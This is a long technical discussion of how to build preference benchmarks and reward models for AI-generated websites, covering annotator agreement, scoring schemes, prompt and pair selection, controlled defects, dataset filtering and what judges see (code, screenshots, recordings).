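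Some of the evidence points to taste. When the 13 returning raters saw the closest pairs again, they kept 92.7% of their choices, but this is weak evidence because the screen showed them their earlier choices. Peng and colleagues (2026) also split the prompts at random into two halves and checked whether each rater gave similar reasons in both. Raters who stressed readability over polish in one half tended to do so in the other, with a typical correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simple versus complete interfaces. Correlations for imagery (0.68) and colour theme (0.53) were lower and based on fewer people. These results show that people explain their choices consistently, but not necessarily that the choices themselves are consistent.

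Bougie and colleagues found something similar in 1-to-9 ratings of how websites look. PerceptUI predicted the exact rating 43.5% of the time with a profile of the participant and 35.5% with a generic profile. Some of that gain may come from predicting who gives generous ratings, which wouldn't help with choosing between two pages.

Part of the low agreement in DesignPref is probably also noise from forced choices. Without a tie option, a designer who saw no difference still had to pick a screen, and about three quarters of all answers expressed the milder preference. The WebDevJudge experts could declare ties and rarely preferred opposite pages, although they compared running websites, where one page may have been broken. The 2026 paper also mentions that some people switched sides when a contested pair, or one like it, came up again.

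The paper's main experiment tries to learn a new person's taste from eight choices. The method treats the person as a mixture of earlier raters:

1. Give each earlier rater the same weight.
2. Show the new person the pair whose answer should reveal most about which raters they resemble.
3. Multiply each rater's weight by the probability that this rater would have given the same answer, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
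4. Repeat for eight pairs.
5. To predict a choice on an unseen pair, find similar pairs in the dataset and combine the raters' answers to them, using the weights.

Before the new person had answered anything, the method used equal weights and was right 61.12% of the time. After eight answers, it was right 62.05% of the time. Nearly all of its advantage over guessing therefore came from preferences that the raters shared.

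The team then tried the method on 12 new users. For each of 20 prompts, a model generated 16 screens, and the method picked one. Its picks won 60.4% of their comparisons with screens from three simpler approaches. A judge chose from the same 16 screens using the user's written description of their taste, and its picks won 50.9%. This is more encouraging than a gain of one percentage point. But none of the three alternatives used the same method with equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from knowing the individual and how much from knowing what people generally like.

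The disagreement seems to be a mixture of taste and noise, but nobody knows the proportions. A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs a few weeks later without seeing their earlier answers. If they repeated 90% of their choices while agreeing with each other on 62%, most of the disagreement would be taste, but if they repeated only 65%, it would be mostly noise.

Until someone does this, a builder can record the share of people who preferred each page as well as the majority's choice. The Bradley-Terry model converts that share into a gap between the two pages' scores. If 16 of 20 people prefer A, the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and if people split evenly, it is zero. But a gap of zero could mean that 20 people hardly cared, or that two groups of ten had firm and opposite views. A reward model with one score per page can't represent that difference, though the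 strength ratings may show it.

### When looks affect judgements of usability

Even one person's overall verdict can mix qualities that the builder wanted to measure separately. Psychologists call it a "halo" when one good quality raises people's opinion of the others. In the classic interface study, *What is beautiful is usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000), participants rated a simulated cash machine before and after using it, and their ratings of beauty and usability correlated strongly both times. The machine's attractiveness affected later ratings of both qualities, but Tractinsky and colleagues found no such effect for its actual usability. If the same is true of websites, a page with a clumsy menu could be voted more usable because people like its colours.

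Later research is less clear. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty* (2010), Hassenzahl and Monk reviewed 25 correlations between beauty and perceived usability from 15 papers and found that they varied widely. They suspected that the studies' methods caused the variation, partly because researchers often hadn't chosen the products systematically. A correlation also can't show that looks caused the usability rating, since a careful team may produce a page that is both attractive and easy to use.

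Experiments that vary the two qualities separately can answer that question, but Grishin and Gillan count only a handful in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*. Their own experiment found that looks had little influence on perceived usability, according to TC Camp's *Does an Attractive Site Really Make for a Usable Experience?* In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 80 people to find specific items in one of four versions of the same online shop, with good or poor looks and good or poor usability. Looks did not change how usable people found the shop, but usability changed how attractive they found it after using it.

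So the halo is a risk for labels, but its size and even its direction seem to depend on the situation. An annotator can rate a page's looks at first sight, since a rating made after the task may partly reflect how well the page worked. The annotator should rate usability only after trying to do something with the page. *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* gives the reason in its title.

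### Combining criteria with a gate or with weights

Generated pages give a further reason to treat looks and function separately. Across 14 generators, *WebRISE* (2026) found that visual quality was not a proxy for behaviour. The failures it recorded include an image editor that crops a picture correctly but undoes the user's earlier rotation.

A benchmark builder who labels each criterion separately may still need one winner per pair. One way to get it is a correctness gate, where a page has to pass the requirement checks before its looks count. The alternative is to weight each criterion and add up the results.

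Suppose page A passes 10 of 10 checks, but only 1 of 5 designers prefers its look. Page B passes 8 of 10, and the other 4 designers prefer its look. With weight w on the checks and 1 − w on looks, the scores are:

$$S_A = 1.0\,w + 0.2\,(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.8\,w$$

$$S_B = 0.8\,w + 0.8\,(1 - w) = 0.8$$

B scores 0.8 whatever the weight. A scores 0.6 when w is 0.5 and 0.92 when w is 0.9. The two tie at w = 0.75, so A wins only if the checks have more than three quarters of the weight. With a gate, A always wins, even if all five designers prefer B.

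The weight of 0.75 is meaningful only for the scales used. Suppose the builder replaced the designers' votes with average ratings of each page's looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and A got 0.5 and B got 0.6. The winner would then change at w = 1/3 instead of 0.75, although the pages would be the same. A builder who takes a weight from another benchmark therefore has to use that benchmark's measurements as well.

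A gate avoids this problem but is sensitive to errors in the checks. The better judge in Chi and colleagues' test recognised 92.1% of the working features. If the judge's errors were independent, a flawless page that had to pass ten such checks would get through the gate only 44% of the time. With weights, the same errors would lower the page's average from 10 checks passed to about 9.2, which would rarely change the winner.

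Strict gates also leave many pairs without a winner. The *WebRISE* tasks have about 12 requirement checks each, and even the generator with the best coverage met only 66.3% of the requirements. Most pages would fail a gate that included every check, and the builder would need another rule for pairs where both pages fail. A gate works better with a short list of things the page is useless without, such as a checkout that accepts an order. The other checks can go into the weighted score. *WebRISE* separates functions the user stated from requirements that any such product would have, which could help the builder draw up the list.

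### WebCoderBench's weights

WebCoderBench is the most detailed attempt at weighting. It tests generators on 1,572 requests from real users and scores each resulting application on 24 metrics. The metrics cover nine areas, including code quality, visual quality, accessibility and how well the functions match the request. Some are calculated by programs and the rest are judged by language models.

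Liu and colleagues set the weights by surveying the staff of a partner company. Respondents ranked the nine areas by importance and then ranked the metrics within each area. Of 899 responses, the team kept the 141 that took longer than two minutes. They turned the ranks into weights with a Borda count, which gives an item more points the higher a respondent places it. Matching the functions to the request received the highest weight, 13.8%, and visual quality the lowest, 9.0%.

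The paper calls these weights aligned with human preference, but respondents ranked a list of criteria and didn't compare any websites in the survey. People may put accessibility above appearance in a questionnaire and then choose the prettier page. The respondents included 39 operations staff and 22 legal staff but only 2 designers. The designers gave visual quality a weight of 20.8%, more than twice the overall figure. Two people are too few to represent designers, but the gap shows how much the weights depend on who answers.

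The Borda count also makes the weights more similar. The published figures fit a scheme with 8 points for first place, 7 for second and so on down to 0 for ninth, which makes 36 points per respondent. Even an area that everybody ranked first would get only 8/36 of the weight, or 22%, which is too little for it to act as a gate. A respondent who thought that working functions mattered ten times as much as tidy code could not express that.

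Before applying the weights, the team converts each metric to standard deviations above or below the average. This puts page speed and icon consistency on the same scale, but one unusual result can then outweigh several good ones. GPT-5-Codex-High was above average on visual quality and on all three measures of how well it matched the request, but it finished ninth of 14, mainly because it lost 7.5 points on maintainability, which combines repeated code with the number of comments. Without the maintainability score, it would have come third. A developer who has to maintain the code may agree with the lower ranking, but visitors to the website never see the comments.

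A builder who has both metric scores and human choices between pages can estimate the weights from the choices instead. This takes a small change to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})}}$$

Here x_A,k is page A's score on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. If people almost never choose a shop with a broken checkout, a working checkout will get a very large weight and act much like a gate, even though nobody decided that in advance. The weights will still reflect the people who made the choices, including any halo effect in their judgements.

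### Which definition to use

For a reward model that will train a general website generator, the best starting point is probably a short pass/fail test of each page's essential functions, followed by the preferences of several people who have used both pages. The panel should include people like the intended users, and they should see any clarification the prompt's author can give. Votes from the prompt's author alone are cheaper and closer to real use, and they suit a large benchmark where the builder can check a sample of them against a panel.

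A benchmark of visual design alone can leave out function and use a panel of designers, as long as its name and description make that limit clear. A company that wants pages in its own style should use its own designer's labels and have a second designer label some of the pairs, to measure how much of the reward model's score depends on one person. For a product that adapts to each user, each label must stay linked to the person who gave it, because a majority label would remove the differences the product needs to learn.

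A/B test winners are suitable for a reward model meant only to predict whether visitors will take a specific action on a commercial page. Excluding winners that rely on misleading visitors would still be wise.

Benchmark builders who want to know where a reward model fails should report accuracy separately for each criterion. Suppose one model is right on 90% of the pairs that differ in function and 55% of those that differ in looks, and another has the opposite results. The two models need different training, but both could have an overall accuracy of about 72%.

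A dataset can serve several of these purposes if it records each annotator's coded ID, their choice, how strongly they preferred it, and the result of every check. Other researchers can then calculate a majority, apply a gate or try new weights. If the dataset includes only the majority, they can't recover the individual votes. The dataset should also include the exact instructions, because a written rubric can make annotators agree more often partly by telling them which criteria to favour.

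## Choosing prompts and making the pairs

Once a builder has decided whose preference counts, they need prompts and at least two candidates for each prompt. These choices matter as much as the labels, because the benchmark can only test a reward model on the kinds of website it includes and the kinds of difference between its candidates.

### Where the prompts come from

Many builders take prompts from the logs of a public site, which contain the requests people really make, including vague and overlong ones. Chi and colleagues drew ArenaWebdevPreferences, a dataset of 6,858 pairs, from Code Arena. The dataset's median prompt has 68 words, but the mean is 408 because some users pasted in whole specifications, the longest 16,240 words. Someone writing prompts for a benchmark would be unlikely to produce such a wide range of lengths.

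Logs also reflect who uses the site. The *BigCodeArena* team advertised in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers to add conversations. Thirteen reported experience with Python and only four with JavaScript or TypeScript, although web design made up 36.1% of all prompts. People who don't program, such as a florist who wants a page for wedding orders, are probably rare visitors to such a site.

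A builder who writes the briefs controls the coverage. Peng and colleagues balanced their 100 descriptions across a list of screen types and expanded each into a fuller prompt. Few people would ask an arena for a phone dialler, but a builder who wants to know how well a reward model judges diallers can include some. The drawback is that real requests are often short, so making a good website means filling in what the user left out, and fuller prompts leave the generator less to fill in.

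A builder can also collect requirements from existing pages. *UI-Bench* describes an earlier benchmark, Design2Code, which asks models to reproduce 484 webpages from screenshots. The original page serves as a rough answer key, but because the task is copying, a page that improves on the original would count as worse. For a preference benchmark, it makes more sense to list what the existing page does (such as a search box, a price filter and a booking form) and give the generator only the list. The same list can supply the requirement checks.

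A builder can combine these sources by setting a number of prompts for each type of website, taking most of them from logs, and writing briefs where the logs have too few, for example for pages in Arabic or forms that have to work without a mouse.

### Different models or repeated samples

Because the arenas pair two different models, the resulting pages differ in many ways at once. Bougie and colleagues note that WebDevJudge's pairs differ in layout, content organisation and how well they do the task, as well as in visual design. This is a realistic test for a reward model that has to compare generators.

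If one generator wins most of the pairs, a reward model can score well by recognising that generator's style. Suppose a new generator beats an older one in 80 of 100 pairs. The builder can remove this clue by keeping the 20 losses and only 20 of the wins, but this discards 60 pairs. Fewer pairs are discarded when the generators are similar in strength.

The way an arena picks its models can make this worse. In *BigCodeArena*, each model i has a weight w_i, and the probability that models i and j meet is:

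$$p(i,j) = \frac{w_i w_j}{\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l}$$

With ten models of equal weight, each appears in 20% of comparisons. The platform temporarily raises the weight of new models so they collect votes quickly. Doubling one model's weight would put it in a third of comparisons. If the new model is also the strongest, its style will predict the winner in a large part of the benchmark.

A builder can avoid the problem by sampling the same model several times. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) describes a large example, in which one model wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions, or roughly 400,000 pages in all. A reward model scored screenshots of the pages, and the team paired the highest-scoring page for each description with a random one. The team used these pairs for training. As a benchmark, they would only measure agreement with the reward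 model that chose the winners, but a builder could generate pages the same way and have people label them.

Pairs from a single generator are closest to what a reward model scores when it is used to train a generator. In Chi and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, the generator made eight websites for each prompt, and the size and direction of each update depended on how a website's score compared with the other seven. A reward model that can tell a strong generator from a weak one might still rank eight attempts by the same generator poorly. Because those attempts can be very similar, the builder should expect more ties and may want to pick the most different pages from each group before paying anyone to label them.

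### Damaging a page on purpose

A third source of candidates is a controlled edit. The builder copies a page and damages one property of the copy, so that the original should be better, and nobody has to vote. *UIClip* (2024), which introduced the screenshot-scoring model of that name, did this with nearly 300,000 pages from the web:

1. Open a page and take a screenshot.
2. Run a short script that damages the design in a known way, for example by adding random noise to the styling values or swapping colours in the palette.
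3. Take another screenshot and record which defects the script introduced.
4. Put all versions of a page in the same part of the data (training, validation or test), so that a model can't recognise a test page from its training.

Making a pair by editing a page lets a builder test one skill at a time. For example, lightening the text until it is hard to read tests contrast. If the edit instead removes the code that runs when a visitor presses "Add to cart", the two pages look identical until someone presses the button, so the pair also shows whether a reward model uses code or interaction.

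The mix of edits needs care because it affects what the overall score measures. *AUV-Bench* (2026) pairs 660 damaged pages with clean versions, and models have to find the defects. Of its 1,209 defects, 713 concern typography, 267 layout and reading flow, 137 spacing, 53 consistency of style and 39 colour. The numbers are uneven because many edits only work on certain pages. An overall score would mostly measure typography. If a model found half of the 39 colour defects, its colour score would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The damaged pages average 1.8 defects each, so many pairs don't isolate a single property.

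Building a whole benchmark from edits has several drawbacks. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) used injected usability defects and acknowledged that these may miss flaws the websites already had, or may not match what people notice. It therefore added 510 pairs of undamaged websites, with 17 people with design backgrounds each judging 30 pairs. Where several people judged the same pair, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.308. Labels for edited pairs are so reliable partly because those pairs are easy to judge.

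Some edits, such as a random colour swap, can leave a page just as attractive or even improve it. People should therefore compare a sample of each kind of edit with the original pages, without knowing which is which. The builder can then drop the kinds of edit where people don't prefer the original.

Edits can also leave traces. *AUV-Bench* had three non-experts compare injected defects with natural ones of the same type, and concluded that the injected ones had no obvious signs of being artificial. But three people is a small sample, and they couldn't notice traces that a reward model might detect in the code. For example, a designer usually writes a margin of 16 pixels, whereas a script that adds random noise may leave 13.7. A reward model could learn that fractional values mean a damaged page. One remedy is to make a harmless edit to the better page as well, such as changing its margin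 to 16.3 pixels, so that both versions contain fractional values.

The position of a defect is worth varying too. In *Long-form RewardBench*, a benchmark for long text answers, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted errors at set positions in answers of different lengths. The accuracy of language-model judges depended strongly on both the error's position and the answer's length, while length affected trained reward models less. A web benchmark could similarly put the same dead link on the landing page in one pair and three clicks deep in another.

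### How WebDevJudge got from 10,501 votes to 654 pairs

Li and colleagues started with a public dataset of votes from WebDev Arena and reduced it in six steps:

| Step | Pairs left | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original votes | 10,501 | |
| Remove exact duplicates of prompts | 6,730 | 36% |
| Remove harmful or unclear prompts and those asking for little interaction | 2,460 | 63% |
| Remove pages whose screenshots show a failure | 1,814 | 26% |
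| Remove pages that return an error code | 1,713 | 6% |
| Take a sample to limit the cost | 700 | 59% |
| Remove harmful or failing pages found during labelling | 654 | 7% |

The second step changes the benchmark most. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how much interaction each prompt called for, and Li and colleagues dropped every prompt below 8. In the worked examples given to the model, a game of chess scored 9, a shop for craft chocolate bars 5, and a request for a uniquely beautiful design 3. About a third of the final prompts still come under "digital design", but these also involve several functions. WebDevJudge is therefore weak evidence about landing pages and portfolios, which are among the most common things people want from a website generator.

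The filter also affects other researchers' results on the benchmark. Bougie and colleagues found that every judge that saw only screenshots agreed poorly with WebDevJudge's labels, and suggested that some preferences depended on things a screenshot can't show. That seems right, but such preferences will be especially common in a benchmark whose prompts were selected for interaction.

Li and colleagues relabelled the pairs partly because they distrusted the "both bad" votes. Users have different ideas of "bad", and one of two bad pages may still be clearly better. The final labels favour the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, with 109 ties. A reward model that always chose the second page would be right on 42% of the pairs.

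### How BigCodeReward selected its votes

*BigCodeArena* collected 14,123 conversations over five months, and its reward-model benchmark, BigCodeReward, uses 4,731 of them. The team removed conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which nobody ran the code.

The paper isn't entirely clear about what a turn is. At one point it describes two turns as one request and one answer, but its averages of 4.12 messages and 2.06 turns per conversation fit only if a turn is a request together with its answer. On that reading, every conversation in BigCodeReward has at least two requests. Only 10.5% of conversations had a single turn. They make up about 1,480 of the 9,392 that dropped out, so most of the others must have dropped out because nobody ran the code or because they lacked something else, such as a vote.

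Because conversations must have two turns, BigCodeReward tests how well reward models judge revised work. In one conversation, the user asked for an event planner and then, finding it boring, asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours. The reward model receives all the user's requests joined together, with only the last answer from each generator. The benchmark excludes users who were satisfied with the first page and left.

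BigCodeReward keeps ties but gives them the same label as "both bad" votes, so a pair of excellent pages can be labelled the same way as a pair of useless ones. If web design makes up the same share of the final set as it did of the original prompts, only about 1,700 pairs concern it. Much of the rest is problem solving, games and scientific computing, so anyone interested in websites should look at the web score separately.

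### How ArenaWebdevPreferences selected its votes

ArenaWebdevPreferences uses votes from July 2026 and is the most specialised of the three datasets. Every pair had to pass a series of rules, each of which limits what a score on the dataset can show:

| Rule | What the pairs leave out |
| --- | --- |
| The user chose a winner | Websites that are equally good or equally bad |
| Both websites build | Failures that a generator will produce in training |
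| Both use one template, with React and Tailwind | Plain HTML, Vue and other frameworks |
| More than 5% of the characters differ | Websites that differ by one small fault |
| The user spent 60 seconds to 10 minutes before voting | Snap judgements and very long tests |
| The vote came from a known country outside the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | The preferences of most European users |

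The last rule probably exists because of privacy law. It doesn't make the labels worse, but a company with mostly German customers can't assume those customers would have voted the same way.

The dataset covers its seven categories fairly evenly, with 1,288 games, 1,246 brand sites, 1,020 content-creation tools, 949 data applications, 904 simulations, 753 designs based on a reference and 698 consumer applications. Even the smallest category is large enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 3.4 points. The public version has 6,390 pairs. It lacks 13% of the brand sites but only 1% of the simulations, so scores on it may differ slightly from those Chi and colleagues published.

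### What the missing pairs would have shown

Failed builds are common in reinforcement learning, so Chi and colleagues needed their fixed penalties. After training, 11.5% of the generator's websites still failed to build with one reward model and 18.7% with another. If failures were just as common during training and independent of each other, 62% and 81% of the groups of eight, respectively, would have contained at least one failure.

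If a benchmark leaves out failures because a program is expected to catch them, its builder should also test the program and the reward model together on a separate set of pairs that includes failures. Otherwise, high accuracy on the benchmark may mislead developers into thinking the reward model can guide training without the program.

Removing ties also leaves a benchmark with no pairs that could show what a reward model responds to when quality is equal. This matters in Chi and colleagues' training method, which converts each website's score to its distance from the average of its group of eight, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward model scores eight equally good websites 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.07. After the division, the differences are the same as if the scores had been 1, 2 and so on up to 8. The generator then learns as strongly from these meaningless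 differences as from real ones.

The 5% rule excludes some important faults. The median website in the dataset has 1,540 lines of code, and a single wrong line can stop a button from working. Two websites that differ only in that line are far less than 5% apart, so a benchmark builder who wants such pairs has to make them with controlled edits.

The effect of the time limits is harder to judge. In *BigCodeArena*, 72% of recorded sessions with a running page lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. If Code Arena's users are similar, a 60-second minimum removes most votes and keeps those of unusually patient people, whose median time was 188 seconds. Their votes are probably more careful, but people who decide at a glance may care more about looks. The comparison is also loose, because *BigCodeArena* measures time from the generator's last message and includes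 any time the user spends away from the screen.

### Getting a useful range of difficulty

All reward models will score near 100% if every pair sets a polished site against a blank page, and their scores will mostly reflect noise in the labels if every pair is a close call. A builder can look for pairs in between by running several reward models and judges from different developers on a first batch, then sorting the pairs by how many models and judges got each one right.

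Keeping only the pairs that a strong judge got wrong raises the share of labelling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and the judge picks the truly better website 90% of the time. It would disagree with the label on 95 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones, so nearly a third of the resulting "hard" set would be mislabelled.

Human agreement helps separate hard pairs from those with no clear winner. If nine of ten annotators prefer the same page and most models choose the other, the pair is hard and worth keeping. If the annotators split five to five, the models' errors are weak evidence of their skill, and the pair belongs with the ties. The builder can also control difficulty through edits, such as making the text slightly too pale in one pair and almost invisible in another.

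### When one page works better and the other looks better

Generators that write good code often design well too, so the page that works better often looks better. If this is true of 80% of the pairs, a reward model that scores only appearance will pick the page that works better 80% of the time. To detect such a model, the builder needs to include enough pairs in which the better-looking page works worse.

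One source is the existing pool of candidates. The builder can search for pairs in which one page passes more requirement checks and the other gets more votes for its appearance. A second source is to make two edits to a good page, one that makes it ugly and one that breaks a function. With both edits applied together as well, this gives four versions and six pairs:

| Pair | Better page | What the pair tests |
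| --- | --- | --- |
| Original and ugly | Original | Looks, when both pages work |
| Original and broken | Original | Function, when both look good |
| Original and ugly-and-broken | Original | Both together, as an easy check |
| Ugly and ugly-and-broken | Ugly | Function, when both look bad |
| Broken and ugly-and-broken | Broken | Looks, when neither works |
| Ugly and broken | Depends on the definition | Which quality counts for more |

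The last pair is the most informative and the only one without an automatic label. Under a correctness gate, the ugly page wins if the other page's broken function is on the list of essentials. Otherwise, people have to decide which page is better.

### Matching length, framework and generator

Better answers are often longer. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. They argue that this needn't be a bias, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. Better websites can also need more code, as a shop does when it has a working basket. But a reward model that scores code higher just for being long can lead a generator to write more than it needs. Chi and colleagues trained one generator with a reward model that was given only code, and another with a reward model that was given interactions but no code. The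 second generator wrote 35.7% less code at comparable quality.

The two websites in a pair can differ in length, as long as length doesn't predict the winner across the benchmark as a whole. If the winner has more code in 600 pairs and less in 400, the builder can keep 400 of each, and always choosing the longer website will then be right half the time. It is safer to balance small and large differences in length separately, because a website with five times as much code may win far more often than one with 10% more.

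Framework is easier to match. In *BigCodeArena*, two answers to one prompt could run in different environments, such as React and a Python framework, so the paper also ranks the generators using only pairs that ran in the same environment. Chi and colleagues' single template also matches the framework but leaves out every other one. A compromise is to pair React pages with React pages and Vue pages with Vue pages, so that the benchmark covers several frameworks but a reward model can't use the framework to pick the winner.

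Matching on several features at once can leave few usable pairs. A builder can check whether matching is necessary by training a simple classifier to predict the winner from the generators' names, the framework, the number of files and the amount of code alone. If the classifier is right on about half of a separate set of pairs without ties, these features are of little use for predicting the winner. If it is right on 65%, a reward model could also reach 65% without judging quality. More targeted tests for exploitable biases can wait until the benchmark is finished.

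### One good website against several worse ones

Instead of pairs, the builder can put one good candidate with several worse ones, as RewardBench 2 does for text. This is closer to best-of-N sampling. Huang and colleagues assembled most of their sets in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes weighted criteria for the prompt.
2. GPT-4o scores every answer on those criteria.
3. A program picks a random answer as the good one, along with three that scored lower. If there aren't three, it picks again.
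4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the good answer with each of the others, and the set stays only if the good answer clearly wins all three comparisons.

A website benchmark could use the same steps to find likely sets, but people should make the final comparisons, since the purpose is to measure how well models agree with people. Each set needs only three comparisons, because nobody has to rank the worse websites against each other.

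All three comparisons have to be right, though. If each has a 90% chance of matching a large panel's judgment, and the errors are independent, all three will match only 73% of the time. Sets of four therefore need clearer differences or more annotators than pairs do.

Huang and colleagues' method also tends to make the generator a clue to which answer is better. Most of their good answers came from large commercial models and most of the worse ones from smaller models, because a weak model seldom produces an answer that is better than three others. To avoid this, all four websites can come from the same generator, or three can be edited copies of the fourth, for example one with poor spacing, one with a dead button and one with a missing section.

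Huang and colleagues had trouble finding three wrong answers for every correct one in mathematical reasoning, so they used pairs instead. Builders who work with strong website generators will probably have similar trouble finding enough websites that don't work, and they can use pairs too. They can also use pairs for close calls and for conflicts between looks and function, where few websites would clearly beat three others.

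## Running the pages and choosing what the reward model sees

Once the pairs exist, a builder has to run every candidate page, first for the annotators and later for the reward models. These runs may be months apart. If a library changes or a photograph disappears from its server in the meantime, the annotator's label and the reward model's score will apply to different versions of the page.

### Keeping a page the same

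Generated code usually leaves a lot open. It may import a charting library without naming a version, load pictures from somebody else's website, or print today's date. A builder can deal with these in order:

1. Install packages from a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library, including the ones that other libraries need.
2. Build the page in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limits on time and memory) and keep the built files along with the source.
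3. Save copies of remote images, fonts and data, then cut off network access.
4. Open the page in one version of one browser, with a fixed clock, random seed and viewport (the visible area of the page).
5. Store a screenshot and a recording, and run a sample of pages again later to see whether anything has changed.

The React template in *BigCodeArena* fixes the versions of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, and the platform's plain HTML environment replaces placeholder image addresses with images embedded in the page. But its templates for Gradio and Streamlit, two Python frameworks for web applications, install whatever version is newest when someone builds the template, so the same program could run differently after a rebuild a year later.

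*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the versions of React and Next.js and exports each ordinary web page as static files. This is a good way to preserve a page, since static files can be served without another build. However, the paper gives only a major version for Tailwind and none for TypeScript. It also names Playwright as the program that controls the browser in one place and Selenium in another, so anyone repeating the work would have to find out which one the team used.

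Tsai et al. and Chi et al. both use a viewport of 1280 by 800 pixels, about the size of a small laptop screen. A page whose menu covers the text on a phone will look fine at that size. A benchmark meant to cover phones also needs screenshots and recordings at phone width.

### The Interaction-as-a-Judge harness

A harness is the program that opens a page, passes actions to it and records what happens. Chi and colleagues describe theirs in unusual detail. It opens each candidate in its own browser session and gives an agent up to 30 steps, where a step is one command, such as a click, a drag or a series of key presses. After each step, the agent receives a new screenshot, the cursor's position and a list of any keys it is holding down. The agent explores each website without seeing the other one, and it can stop early if nothing is left to try.

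The team compared three ways of choosing the actions:

- In iterative use, the agent looks at each new screenshot before it picks the next action.
- In one-shot use, the agent reads the code and the first screenshot, then writes the whole list of actions in advance.
- In heuristic use, a program clicks at random among the visible buttons, links and text fields, with a 12% chance of paging down instead.

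Recording all 6,858 pairs takes up to 411,480 model calls with iterative use, 13,716 with one-shot use, and none with random clicking.

An agent may take several seconds to choose a move in a game, and the player's character can die in that time. The harness therefore controls the game's timers and animation. It pauses the game between actions, and each action moves the game forward by at most half a second. Without the pause, a recording would partly reflect the agent's speed.

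A recording of thirty half-second steps covers at most 15 seconds of play. The people who voted on these pairs typically took about three minutes, so a recording can easily miss a fault they found on the second level.

Other applications run in real time, and the harness waits for the page to settle after each action. The agent's instructions still incorrectly describe the page as paused while the agent thinks. This is harmless for a to-do list, but an agent testing a stopwatch could wrongly conclude that the stopwatch runs too fast.

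### What a score means when people and models see different things

Suppose that in 20% of pairs the winner depends on something that appears only when somebody uses the page. A perfect reward model that sees only screenshots will be right on the other 80% and will guess correctly on about half of the 20%, so it will score about 90%. No amount of training would remove the remaining errors, because the screenshots don't contain the information needed to pick the winner.

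Judges often see less of an application than the people whose votes they predict. Voters on *BigCodeArena* could use the running application and edit its code, while the judges in BigCodeReward received at most the first screenshot of it. The reported scores are useful, but they measure how well a judge predicts a user's vote from less information than the user had, which differs from how well it evaluates applications.

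A benchmark can also show a judge more than the annotators were told to consider. Li and colleagues told their annotators to base every decision on using the page, but three of the 13 criteria in their standard instructions for judges concerned code quality, such as readability. A judge that followed those instructions would sometimes prefer the page with tidier code, and the benchmark would count this as an error if the annotators preferred the other page.

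A builder should therefore give reward models everything that could have affected the label and avoid having them judge anything else. To measure what recordings leave out, the builder can have one group of annotators judge pairs from the recordings alone and another group judge pairs using the live pages. If the first group matches the labels on 80% of pairs and the second on 85%, the recordings lower agreement by about 5 points.

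### Code and screenshots

Li and colleagues tested five judges on WebDevJudge with only the first screenshot of each page, only the code, or both. The judges compared the two pages side by side and could also answer "tie". These are their accuracies:

| Judge | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
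| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Removing the code lowered scores by 4 to 11 points, while removing the screenshots lowered them by less than 3. For GPT-4.1, the screenshots changed the total by five pairs out of 654.

Looks may matter more than these results suggest. WebDevJudge kept only prompts that call for a lot of interaction, and the first screenshot often shows little of what such a page does. A model can also read much of the design from the code, including colours, font sizes and spacing. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, when models were probably better at reading code than pictures.

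Judges were sometimes less accurate with both code and screenshots than with just one of them. When the judges rated each page separately, GPT-4.1 was right on 62.7% of pairs with code alone and 60.9% with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with screenshots alone, at 53.4%, compared with 50.3% with both.

BigCodeReward has a larger comparison of this kind, with 15 models. Each model judged the pairs first from the code alone and then from the code with its execution results (screenshots, plots or text logs). The models chose between A, B and a tie, so random guessing would score about 33%. Thirteen of the 15 scored higher with the execution results. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, the best overall result.

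The gain depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 61.6% to 65.8% on web design and from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams. This makes sense because a diagram is hard to picture from its code and a single image shows all of it, while a screenshot shows only the top layer of a web application.

Some of the gain may also come from crashes. Unlike WebDevJudge and Chi and colleagues' dataset, BigCodeReward apparently kept programs that failed, so the execution results can show that a program crashed.

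With execution results, InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8% overall and from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design. *BigCodeArena* attributes such drops to instability when models have to combine text and images. The results by topic support this and suggest that the images are the problem. On problem solving, where the output is more likely to be text, InternVL3-78B improved from 50.7% to 54.5%, and the smaller InternVL3-38B also improved, although it got worse overall.

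InternVL3-78B scored higher than GPT-4o (54.6%) when given only the code, but very poorly when also given execution results. Builders should publish both scores for every model that accepts images, because reporting only the second would have hidden the first result.

### What a recording adds

Chi and colleagues compared code alone, code with a screenshot of the whole landing page, and code with both the screenshot and a recording. They ran each judge twice on every pair, once with the websites in each order, and averaged the results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.6% on code alone, 67.6% with the screenshot added, and 69.1% with an iterative recording added as well. The gain from the recording amounts to about 100 more correct pairs out of 6,858.

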